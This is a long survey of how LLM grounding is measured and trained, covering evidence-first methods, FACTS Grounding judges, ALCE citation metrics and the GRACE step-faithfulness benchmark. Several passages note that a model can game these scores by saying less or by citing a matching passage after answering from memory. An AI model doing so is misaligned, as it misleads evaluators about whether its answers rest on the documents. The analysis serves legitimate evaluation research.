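Choosing the evidence also takes reasoning. An example from other researchers' work is the question of which body of water is near the birthplace of George Mills, a footballer. One passage gives his birthplace as Deptford, and another places Deptford on the south bank of the Thames. To quote both sentences, a model must have connected them before it starts the part labelled "reasoning". In that part, the model may only be writing up a decision it has already made, which would explain why the reasoning hardly varies. An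 evaluator who picks the best evidence is probably picking the best reasoning too.

The 63.0% needs even more caution. The stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the reference answer along with the question when it extracted the evidence. It would tend to quote the sentence containing the answer and omit sentences about other possible answers, so its selection may leak the answer. The smaller model could then do well by naming whatever the quotations had in common. The figure shows how well a model can do with evidence selected using the correct answer, which no real system has. Using MuSiQue's own gold paragraphs in full would probably leak less.

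Even with this help, the model got 37% of the questions wrong, so poor evidence wasn't the only obstacle. In the same paper's error analysis on LongBench v2, a benchmark of long and varied documents, the model trained only on answers made more errors by reasoning badly from the right evidence (20.7%) than by failing to find it (17.7%). EAPO reduced both, to 15.4% and 13.5%.

### Accuracy went up, but did reliance?

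Guan and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks. The figures are average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model | 58.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2% | 53.8% | 55.0% |

Any training on long documents may help, so the effect of the evidence reward is the difference between the last two columns, which is 2.5, 3.9 and 1.2 points. The models trained only on answers also wrote an evidence section, so these differences show the effect of rewarding good quotations, not of quoting first. Training on answers alone produced two-thirds of the Instruct model's total improvement.

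The gains may also be somewhat overstated. Guan and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 by comparing results on the same benchmarks, and they report no margins of error. The reasoning model's largest gain over the answer-only version, from 63.0% to 70.4%, was on questions about long structured data. Most of the scores on that benchmark are consistent with a test of 27 questions. If that is its size, the gain is two more correct answers.

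None of these figures measures whether the model's answers rest on the documents. A model might score higher because it reads the documents better, or because training has made it better at recalling answers and then finding sentences that match them. Guan and colleagues write that the evidence reward makes the model answer from memory less often, but they did not test this by altering or removing the evidence.

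Three annotators looked at 100 questions that both versions of the model had answered correctly, and judged whether the evidence section alone was enough to derive the answer. They found that it was enough in 97.3% of cases for EAPO and 92.6% for the answer-only version. This is good evidence that EAPO's quotations support its answers better, at least when the answers are correct, although a post-rationalised answer would also pass this test.

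Quoting doesn't show that a model has used the text well. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seven reasoning models copied from long arithmetic puzzles into their reasoning traces. All seven copied more as the puzzles got longer. At 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than half of the ten-token stretches in the traces of the small Qwen3.5-9B were copied verbatim from the prompt.

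DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55–64% accurate when less than 40% of its trace was copied text, and at most 11% accurate above that. It tended to copy from the facts needed for the solution when it answered correctly, and from everywhere when it answered wrongly. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, and confusion may cause a model to copy more. Still, it suggests that evaluators should look at what a model quotes rather than whether it quotes.

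### Changing only the order

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested the evidence-first idea without any training. The evidence came from a knowledge graph, a database of three-part facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 125 questions, each with about 50 facts. These normally included the *answer path*, the facts that lead from the question to the answer. In the standard prompt, Canedo asked for an answer followed by the facts used, and in the evidence-first prompt, for the facts before the answer.

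Across 1,500 trials, asking first for the evidence raised the evidence score by 0.028 and lowered the answer score by 0.021, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Canedo concludes that the models became better at identifying relevant facts but that this didn't improve their answers.

The evidence score is the share of cited facts that appear among the supplied facts, whether or not they are relevant. A model that cites three real but useless facts gets a perfect score. A higher score therefore means that a smaller share of the facts the models cited were missing from the supplied set. The models may also have chosen better facts, but the score doesn't measure this or whether the answer depended on them.

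It is also unclear whether both changes are real. Canedo gives no margin of error for either, but other comparisons in the paper suggest how large it might be. Two comparisons of answer scores over the same 125 questions have 95% intervals of −0.019 to +0.031 and −0.006 to +0.018. The drop of 0.021 would be within the margin of error if its interval were as wide as the first, but not if it were as narrow as the second. The one comparable interval for the evidence score, based on 77 questions, extends about 0.02 either side. The rise of 0.028 in the evidence score is therefore probably real, but the drop in the answer score may not be. The 1,500 trials reduce the uncertainty less than 1,500 separate questions would, because they repeat the same 125 questions.

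These results are compatible with those of Guan and colleagues. On average, 23 of Canedo's 50 facts were on the answer path, so there was little to search through. When Canedo replaced all the other facts with facts from an unrelated question, the answer score changed by only 0.003. If irrelevant facts do so little harm, selecting facts better can't help much. Guan and colleagues worked with documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and their gains came from choosing or rewarding better evidence. Taking the two studies together, I think writing the evidence first does little by itself, but choosing it well helps when it is hard to find.

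### "Use only the provided facts"

Canedo's standard prompt also told the models to answer using only the provided facts, a common instruction in systems of this kind. When the prompt contained no facts, models scored 0.035 with this instruction and 0.299 when they were free to use their own knowledge. The instruction therefore kept the models from giving many correct answers that they could produce without the facts.

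Canedo initially drew the wrong conclusion by comparing models that had both the facts and the restriction with models that had neither. The facts seemed to lower scores on harder questions, by 0.082 on those involving three relations and by 0.338 on those involving four. When both groups had the restriction, the facts instead raised the scores by 0.268 and 0.147, though the second figure is based on 12 questions and could be chance. Canedo retracted the original finding.

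Estimating reliance by comparing scores with and without documents has the same problem. If only the group with documents has the restriction, the documents look less useful than they are. If both groups have it, the model isn't allowed to answer from memory even when it has no documents. The score without documents then mostly measures how well the model follows instructions rather than what it remembers, and the difference exaggerates how much it needed the documents.

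Canedo also gave the models facts from a different question. With the restriction, the answer score fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Without it, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.231. The remaining score came from memory, since the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest.

Under the restriction, correct answers did depend on having the right facts in the prompt. But a model could behave this way by recalling the answer and using the facts only to decide whether it was allowed to give it. This would still count as reliance, because changing the evidence would change the answer, but the content of the answer would come from memory. To rule this out, an evaluator has to supply facts that point to a different answer, which Canedo didn't do.

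Canedo tried to measure how much the restriction lowers the score when the right facts are present, but the prompts with and without it also produced answers in different formats. The restriction appeared to lower the score by 0.045 or raise it by 0.039, depending on how the scoring program extracted answers from free text, and both results were statistically significant. Evidence-first prompts also change the format, so a small difference in accuracy between an evidence-first prompt and an ordinary one may come from the scoring program.

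### Feeding in the evidence step by step

In another experiment, Canedo split each question into steps and gave the models only the correct facts for each step, plus the answer from the previous step. Although this resembles Selection-Inference with a perfect selector, it scored 0.520, lower than when the models received all the facts at once (0.578) or only the whole answer path (0.604).

The useful comparison is with 0.604, because both conditions supplied the relevant facts and left out the distractors. The loss must therefore come from splitting up the facts. Canedo attributes it to the models losing their overall view of the problem.

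This could happen in at least two ways. First, if one step gives a wrong answer, the next step has nothing to check it against. Second, many of the questions aren't chains. Of the 43 that involve three or more relations, only 11 are simple sequences, while ten ask for something that satisfies several conditions at once. A system that settles on an answer using only the first condition may pick one that fails the others. In Selection-Inference, by contrast, the selection model keeps the whole context and every earlier conclusion.

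### Two earlier designs

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method in which a model writes summaries and long answers from the passages it selects, instead of merely after selecting them. The model first copies out relevant passages, and code discards any that it can't find in the documents, a check that EAPO's reward lacks. The model then sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write. It writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it, and the group serves as that sentence's citation.

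Human raters found that citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences in long answers, compared with 87.6% for a method that cites whole documents. The citations were about 45 times shorter, and checking took 35 seconds instead of 59. For summaries, checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22, but support was lower, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%, partly because a whole document supports more than a short passage does.

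The unsupported sentences show that the model didn't always rely only on the selected passages when writing. Of 109 such sentences, about 42% had partial support, and the details missing from the selected passage were usually in the text right next to it. The model could use them because it receives the full documents with the selected passages highlighted. Slobodkin and colleagues also warn that a mistake at one stage can carry over to the next.

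*Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (Parvez, 2024) offers a simpler design that needs only prompts. The one-step version, Chain of Evidences, asks for an answer "with evidence and explanation" from the context. The two-step version, Evidence to Generate, adds a second call that receives the question and the model's evidence but not the original documents. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two of ten documents, this raised the share of exactly matching answers from 43.4% to 47.1% for the ChatGPT of the time.

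Hiding the documents prevents the second call from consulting them, but the "evidence" it receives is the model's own explanation of an answer it has already given, so it may simply repeat that answer. The second call also lacks information it needs when the first call finds only part of the evidence. Parvez recommends adding the original documents back for questions with several parts, but then the second call is no longer limited to the evidence from the first.

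A strong focus on the text can also make a model miss the point of a question. Asked who has the most trophies in the Premier League, the system answered Alan Shearer, because the text said he held the record for goals. An ordinary chain of thought gave the correct answer, Manchester United.

### Selecting once, or revising the selection

All of these methods assume that a model can recognise the relevant evidence at the start, but it may not be able to. The George Mills question doesn't mention Deptford, so a passage about Deptford looks irrelevant until the model has found where Mills was born. A model can make this connection internally when there are two short passages, but this gets harder with more steps and longer documents. A passage that looked right at first may also turn out to be about the wrong person.

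Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, argue that several recent training methods, including that of Guan and colleagues, encourage a model to stop searching once it has found something plausible, because they reward a single selection. In their own method, the model keeps a list of evidence that it can edit while it works. It can add a passage, drop one, or link two by explaining how they jointly support an answer.

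To reward these actions, they measure the value of a list of evidence *E* for a question *Q*. A separate, fixed model (the verifier) receives the question and the list, and the program computes how surprising the verifier finds the correct answer. Call this ℓ(Q, E), the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the value is

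V(Q, E) = [ℓ(Q, ∅) − ℓ(Q, E)] / ℓ(Q, ∅)

where ∅ is an empty list. If the evidence makes the correct answer easier to predict, the value is positive. Dropping a passage earns a reward when *V* rises as a result. Adding one earns a reward if *V* rises at once, or if *V* would fall when that passage was removed from the final list. The second condition is there for cases like Deptford, where neither passage helps much without the other.

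The largest of the three models tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 43.5% on LongBench v2 after training on answers alone. Adding a reward for selecting the gold evidence raised this to 44.6%, and MAVEN reached 48.8%. MAVEN also beat the best alternative by more than three points on both smaller models. Gao and Marttinen show that rewarding the edits works better than rewarding only the final selection, but they didn't run EAPO itself, so they haven't shown that MAVEN beats it. The value *V* measures how much the evidence helps the verifier predict the answer, not whether the model under training relied on that evidence, since that model might have answered from memory.

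The argument for revising is stronger when the documents don't fit into the model's input. *LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of US Treasury documents containing about 100 million tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash answered 15.8% of the questions correctly when a search program picked passages in advance. It answered 60.2% correctly with LongHarness, which lets the model keep searching, record what information is still missing, and correct or withdraw earlier evidence.

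Most of that gain comes from continuing to search, since the same model scored 48.1% with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent program. Managing the evidence helped less, since a version of LongHarness that only accumulated evidence still scored 56.4%. The gap was wider on a larger collection with harder questions, where that version scored 51.1% and the full system scored 61.1%. These are single runs, so the smaller gap may be partly luck.

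In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have the model quote a fact whenever a step in its reasoning needs one. They reward quotations that let a second model work out the answer without the rest of the text. Unlike Guan and colleagues, they also tested their models on passages with altered facts.

On questions about a single altered fact, REFACT training raised the share of answers from the small Qwen3-4B model that exactly matched the passage from 51.9% to 69.0%. The share of remembered answers fell from 17.1% to 11.6%. An earlier method that also puts evidence into the reasoning reduced remembered answers to 12.8%, so most of that drop isn't specific to REFACT. On questions that required several steps, the trained model still gave the remembered answer 16.2% of the time, down from 20.7%.

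## Scoring support against a document: FACTS Grounding and citation metrics

Human annotators are too slow to compare dozens of models on thousands of long responses, so most benchmarks use a program to judge whether a response is supported. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, checks a whole response against one document, while ALCE, from Princeton University, checks each sentence against the short passages that sentence cites.

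### From prompt to score

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,719 tasks, 860 public and 859 private. Each task combines a document from the web, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. One covers American court rulings on medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" Another is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and what they mean for the people who do that job now.

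The task writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so most of the tasks involve finding and restating information. Google DeepMind (2024) classifies 31.6% of the tasks as fact finding and 29.7% as finding and summarising.

In the first version, three model judges scored every response: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scoring has three steps:

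1. Each judge decides whether the response adequately addresses the request. If all three decide that it doesn't, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.
2. Each judge decides whether the prompt, including the document, supports every claim in the response. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. Greetings and other text that makes no factual claim need no support.
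3. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it found accurate, and the final score is the average over the judges.

The eligibility check exists because a response can be fully supported by the document and still be useless. Suppose the document is a company's annual report, and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. One of Jacovi and colleagues' examples of an ineligible response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

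Without the check, a model could raise its score by saying less, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each claim had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with one claim would pass 98% of the time and a response with twenty claims would pass only 67% of the time.

The eligibility check seems to catch only the worst cases. In a test on 450 human-labeled responses, each judge appears to have missed 63–81% of the ineligible ones, and requiring all three to agree before disqualifying a response makes the check even more lenient. Jacovi and colleagues chose that rule to keep the focus on support. Disqualifying responses lowered the models' scores by only 1–5%, but it moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

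### New judges in version 2

Version 2 came out on 9 December 2025 as part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which also tests models on remembered facts, web search and images. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, holds the private tasks and runs the tests. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the Grounding tasks unchanged but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the prompt that tells the judges how to check support.

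They chose the new judges by comparing candidates' ratings of 320 responses with human ratings. The percentages they report imply that people rated 252 of these responses grounded, meaning fully supported, and 68 ungrounded. The same percentages imply the following errors.

| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 58 | 3 |
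| GPT-4o | old | 48 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | old | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | new | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 35 | 42 |

All three original judges passed most of the ungrounded responses, which is a good reason to replace those judges. The new judges still passed 51% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 32% (GPT-5) of these responses. The test included only 68 ungrounded responses, so either figure could easily be off by ten points.

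The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 passed about as many ungrounded responses as GPT-4o. With the new prompt, it passed 64% of all 320 responses, down from 88%. People had passed 79%, so GPT-5 was too lenient with the old prompt and too harsh with the new one.

Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1. Choosing by plain accuracy would have favoured different ones. Because 79% of the responses were grounded, a program that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%) with the new prompt. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, grounded and ungrounded, so the 68 ungrounded responses count as much as the 252 grounded ones. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses the judge put in that class that belong there) and recall (the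 share of responses belonging there that the judge found). The program that passes everything would get a macro-F1 of about 44 out of 100, and the two chosen judges each got about 65.

The original judges had done better when Jacovi and colleagues validated them on about 400 other responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly labeled 56% of the ungrounded responses as grounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and GPT-4o 32%. Those figures may understate the judges' error rates, since the researchers tried seven prompts for each judge and kept the one that did best on these same responses. The later test set may also contain subtler mistakes, if newer models wrote its responses. Either way, a judge's error rate on one set of responses doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

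### What a leaderboard score means

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Grounding score, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, with margins of error of about two points. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o4 mini scored lowest, at 29.3%. On 25 March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17%. All these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

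The top score in the first version's paper was higher, at 83.6%, and went to a much older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. The judges changed between versions, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, and the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse at using documents.

A score of 76% also doesn't mean that people would find unsupported claims in the other 24% of responses. If the two new judges made errors at the rates in the table, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and a model with no grounded responses would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 (36.2%) and o4 mini scored below 42%, so either many of their responses were ineligible or the judges' error rates differ from model to model. A gap of twenty points between two models probably reflects a real difference, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

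### Citation recall and precision

Citations show which part of a document supports which claim, whereas a FACTS score covers the whole response. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way of scoring citations. Its benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), has 3,000 questions from three datasets. For each question, a system searches a large collection of 100-word passages and writes an answer, citing up to three passages per sentence. ALCE then uses an entailment model called TRUE to check whether the cited passages support each sentence.

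Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the entailment model classifies text P as supporting sentence s, and 0 otherwise. Let Cᵢ be the set of passages cited for sentence sᵢ.

- *Citation recall* is a score for each sentence. It is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, with all the cited passages joined into one text. Otherwise it is 0. The recall of the response is the average over its sentences.
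- *Citation precision* is a score for each citation. It is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. The precision of the response is the average over its citations.

A citation c is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence alone, φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, *and* the other citations support the sentence without it, φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1. Because of the second condition, passages that support a sentence only in combination are not marked irrelevant. In the George Mills example, neither the passage about his birthplace nor the one about Deptford supports the answer alone, but removing either one leaves the answer unsupported, so both citations count as relevant.

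Suppose a model has four passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Passage A gives the opening year as 1937, B describes the bridge as linking San Francisco with Marin County, C gives its colour as International Orange, and D names Joseph Strauss as chief engineer. The model writes four sentences, with one redundant citation, one wrong citation and one missing citation.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
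|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| The bridge links San Francisco with Marin County. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| The bridge's chief engineer was Joseph Strauss. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
| The bridge is painted International Orange. | none | 0 | – |

Averaged over the four sentences, recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and over the four citations, precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The missing citation lowers only recall, the redundant one lowers only precision, and the wrong one lowers both. All four sentences are true and supported somewhere in the passages, so a FACTS judge that made no mistakes would pass the whole answer.

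If passage C had also described where the bridge goes, ALCE would not have penalised the citation, and precision would have been 3/4. Gao and colleagues allow this redundancy because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may want them to, for example with medical advice.

Later work still uses these definitions. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) adds a citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores:

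F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the bridge answer this is 0.5, or 0.6 if passage C had supported its sentence.

ALCE is open to the same trick as FACTS. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, Gao and colleagues answered each question with the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. This gave a citation recall and precision of 98.7%, compared with a recall of 73.6% for the ChatGPT of the time. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the reference answers, while ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%. ALCE has no eligibility check and instead reports correctness and fluency next to the citation scores, so the citation scores alone don't guard against this trick.

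### Where these measures go wrong

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE's verdicts with human judgements of answers from 2023 models. The automatic recall score matched human judgements on 85.1% of sentences and caught 82.3% of those that people found insufficiently supported. These results are much better than the FACTS judges', but the task is easier because TRUE checks one sentence at a time against at most three 100-word passages. Jacovi and colleagues note that such specialised classifiers can't handle long inputs or can't do the reasoning that these checks require.

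Precision is less reliable, with 77.6% agreement. When ALCE marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, largely because the entailment model outputs only yes or no, with no option for partial support. Suppose a sentence gives both the bridge's opening year and its route, and cites passage A, which has only the year, along with an encyclopaedia entry that has both. Passage A scores 0, even though it supports half of the claim, because it doesn't support the whole sentence and the entry does so alone. If even one detail in a sentence lacks support, the sentence gets a recall of 0 and every citation attached to it gets a precision of 0.

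An average over sentences also gives trivial and important claims equal weight. If the model adds four obvious sentences to the bridge answer, each with a correct citation, recall and precision both rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the original faults remain. FACTS avoids this by failing the whole response for one unsupported claim, but this penalises long answers.

Splitting an answer into sentences can also remove context needed to understand a claim. If the model writes "It opened in 1937" about the bridge and wrongly cites a passage about New York's Lincoln Tunnel, which opened the same year, nothing in the entailment model's input shows that "it" is a bridge. Rashkin and colleagues avoided this problem by having raters judge a standalone paraphrase, but ALCE passes the sentence to the entailment model unchanged. FACTS judges receive the whole response, which includes the context.

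Small numerical errors are probably harder to catch than invented events. If a response changes 1937 to 1936, almost all of its wording can still match the document, and a FACTS judge may have to find the correct date among 32,000 tokens. The error rates in the validation tables don't separate wrong digits from invented events, so they don't show how often judges miss each. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch a wrong drug dose or contract sum.

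Model judges also favour their own responses. In the first version of FACTS, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Judges differ far more in strictness. On the public tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of GPT-4o's responses, while GPT-4o passed only 71.7% of its own. Strictness has little effect on the ranking because every model faces the same judges. Favouritism can affect the ranking, because averaging evens it out only if every company has a judge on the panel. Version 2 has no judge from Anthropic or from xAI, the developer of Grok. If the bias is still about three points, one judge out of two would raise its own model's average by about a point and a half. That is too little to explain the twelve-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could change the order of models with close scores.

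Using a metric to choose answers makes the metric less accurate. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four responses to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In the ASQA sample that people also rated, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the entailment model happened to overrate. Training a model to raise such a score could well have the same effect.

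### The same sentence from the page or from memory

Better judges would reduce most of these errors, but no comparison of texts can show whether a model relied on the document, as with the bridge's opening year. This limit applies to model judges, entailment models and checks on each reasoning step, such as GRACE. For example, one public FACTS task supplies a list of money-saving tips for college students and asks for some of them, but a model could suggest making a budget without using the list.

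Jacovi and colleagues describe their score as measuring whether responses are "grounded exclusively in the provided context". The judges can test whether the document supports a claim, but not whether the model got the claim from the document. A claim the model drew from elsewhere will therefore pass if the document happens to contain it too, and otherwise fail, at least if the judge notices it.

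Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the documents come from the web and may be in the models' training data. They argue that the comparison between models is still fair because the requests are new and all leading models have trained on large amounts of web text. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show that any particular answer came from the document.

Models probably can't get high scores from memory alone, because many requests are about what a particular document contains. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had almost equal Grounding scores, even though they got 76.4% and 30.7% right, respectively, on the suite's test of remembered facts. This second piece of evidence is weak, because the memory test covers different facts from the documents.

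In a more direct example from ALCE, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages, then had a search program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, even though the answers could not have depended on passages the model never received. Meta's original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model received the passages, but its citation recall was 10.6%. Gao and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. The answers written without the passages therefore scored higher for support than answers that drew on them.

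ChatGPT's citation recall was far lower without passages than the 73.6% it reached with them. Gao and colleagues found that its answers from memory were often correct but unlike any passage the search had found, so there was nothing suitable to cite. A low score can therefore reveal that a model answered from memory, provided the passages don't support the answer. This is less likely to work when the passages are in the prompt, because the model can post-rationalise by answering from memory and then citing a passage that fits.

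Support may still be enough for a reader who only wants to verify a claim. ALCE suits this purpose, and Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can check them more easily than whole web pages. But neither benchmark alters its documents to contradict what models have learned, so a high score on either does little to predict whether a model will follow the document or its own knowledge when the two disagree.

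## GRACE: checking each reasoning step against the evidence

FACTS Grounding and ALCE score the text that a model gives the user. A model that reasons step by step also writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and that trace can contain a false step even when the answer passes both benchmarks. GRACE, the benchmark that the term "context-faithful" comes from, scores each step in the trace.

Pham and colleagues define a reasoning step as faithful if the supplied references support every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. The deduction may combine facts from several passages or apply a rule that a passage states. A claim with no basis in the references makes the step unfaithful, even if the claim is true.

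Pham and colleagues took 15,706 questions from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to chain facts across several Wikipedia passages, with irrelevant passages mixed in. ReClor (American business and law school admission tests) and LogiQA (Chinese civil service exams) require deductions from one short passage. Many exam questions ask which new fact would weaken an argument. The passage can't support the answer to such a question, so they removed 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

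Ten models answered the questions: five versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They were instructed to reason only from the references and to cite them at each step. This produced about 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps.

### Eight kinds of error

Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B criticise a sample of reasoning steps in free text to find out how steps go wrong. A program grouped about 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters, and people merged those into eight types. Four of the types concern mishandled evidence and come almost entirely from the Wikipedia questions.

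| Error | In the passages | In the model's step |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | Nothing on where the director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome, since his film is Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned is there |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won it |
| Confusion | Finland's term for a type of college is *ammattikorkeakoulu*; the Dutch term is *hogeschool* | Both countries use *hogeschool* |
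| Evidence neglect | The era in which the Circus Maximus was built | The references don't give a date |

The other four are invalid inferences, and they come from the exam questions.

| Error | In the passage | In the model's step |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Inability to unite is necessary for influence |
| Wrong argument reading | An anti-French alliance fought Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
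| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |

Pham and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Google's Gemma as the critic and arrived at the same eight types. But people did the final merging both times, and they may have had the first list in mind when making the second.

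Groundedness violations make up 46.2% of the evidence errors in the test set. This category combines made-up information, outside knowledge and inferences that go too far, so GRACE's labels don't show how often a model relied on memory.

### Who labelled the steps

Three model judges, two Qwens and a Gemma, then labelled each step as faithful or unfaithful and gave each unfaithful step an error type. All three agreed on faithfulness for 79.2% of steps. The training set of 6,915 traces comes from cases where they agreed, plus some where they voted two to one for unfaithful. The two Qwens may share blind spots, so these labels are less certain than the word "consensus" implies.

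Four people labelled the test set of 437 traces and 2,044 steps. Two of them read each trace, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for error type. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement. However, the annotators could see the correct answer while they worked, which may have made them more lenient towards steps that led to it.

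### Right answers after bad steps

Test traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer 49.5% of the time (51.6% on the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% on the exam questions). Some of this is luck, because the exam questions are multiple-choice and many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions compare two things, so a model can reason badly and still pick the right answer.

Pham and colleagues give an example of another cause. The question is about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters, and a passage lists IF Brommapojkarna as his first club. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the club's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm, a fact that appears in none of the passages, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

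The annotators could catch this use of memory only because the passages lacked the fact. If a passage had included the fact that Bromma is in Stockholm, the same sentence would have counted as faithful, whether the model took the fact from the passage or from memory. Step labels therefore have the same limit as the scores for whole answers.

A model can also correct itself. In one exam question, a principle defines fraud as selling an item you *know* to be defective while calling it sound. Wilton sold a bicycle he knew very little about, and the passage concludes that he committed fraud. Qwen3-8B first accepted this, then noticed in the next step that Wilton hadn't known about the fault, and picked the right criticism of the argument. The first step still counts as unfaithful. (By the filter's own rules this question should probably have gone, because it asks for a flaw in an argument.)

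The 49.5% is not a rate for ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues wanted a hard test and chose traces on which the three judges disagreed. Judges presumably agree most readily on blatant errors, which are probably more likely to spoil the answer. If so, leaving out traces with such errors raises the figure. The test set also gives ten models roughly equal weight, although their error rates range from 16.1% of steps for Gemma-4-31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Still, the figure shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of sound steps, at least on hard cases.

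*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unsupported statements in a reasoning trace matter when the final answer is right. The researchers gave two small reasoning models questions about news articles, took correct answers whose traces contained unsupported statements, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those statements. The models got 59% and 49% of the new questions wrong. These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers kept the most damaging of five questions for each case. But they do suggest that many of the unsupported statements reflected a real misreading of the article that the original question did not test.

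Requiring every sentence in a trace to be supported exaggerates the problem for models that write long traces. For the smaller of these models, a judge found 67.4% of answers supported but only 6% of traces fully supported. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, the share of supported traces rose to 39.1%.

### Finding the bad steps automatically

A person can't read every trace, so Pham and colleagues tested whether models could do the labelling. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average F1 of 81.5 for telling faithful steps from unfaithful ones. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, Gemma-4-31B 77.5 and Llama-3.1-8B 45.8. If the score refers to finding the unfaithful steps, as is usual, a program that flagged every step would average about 55, which is higher than the smallest models scored. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

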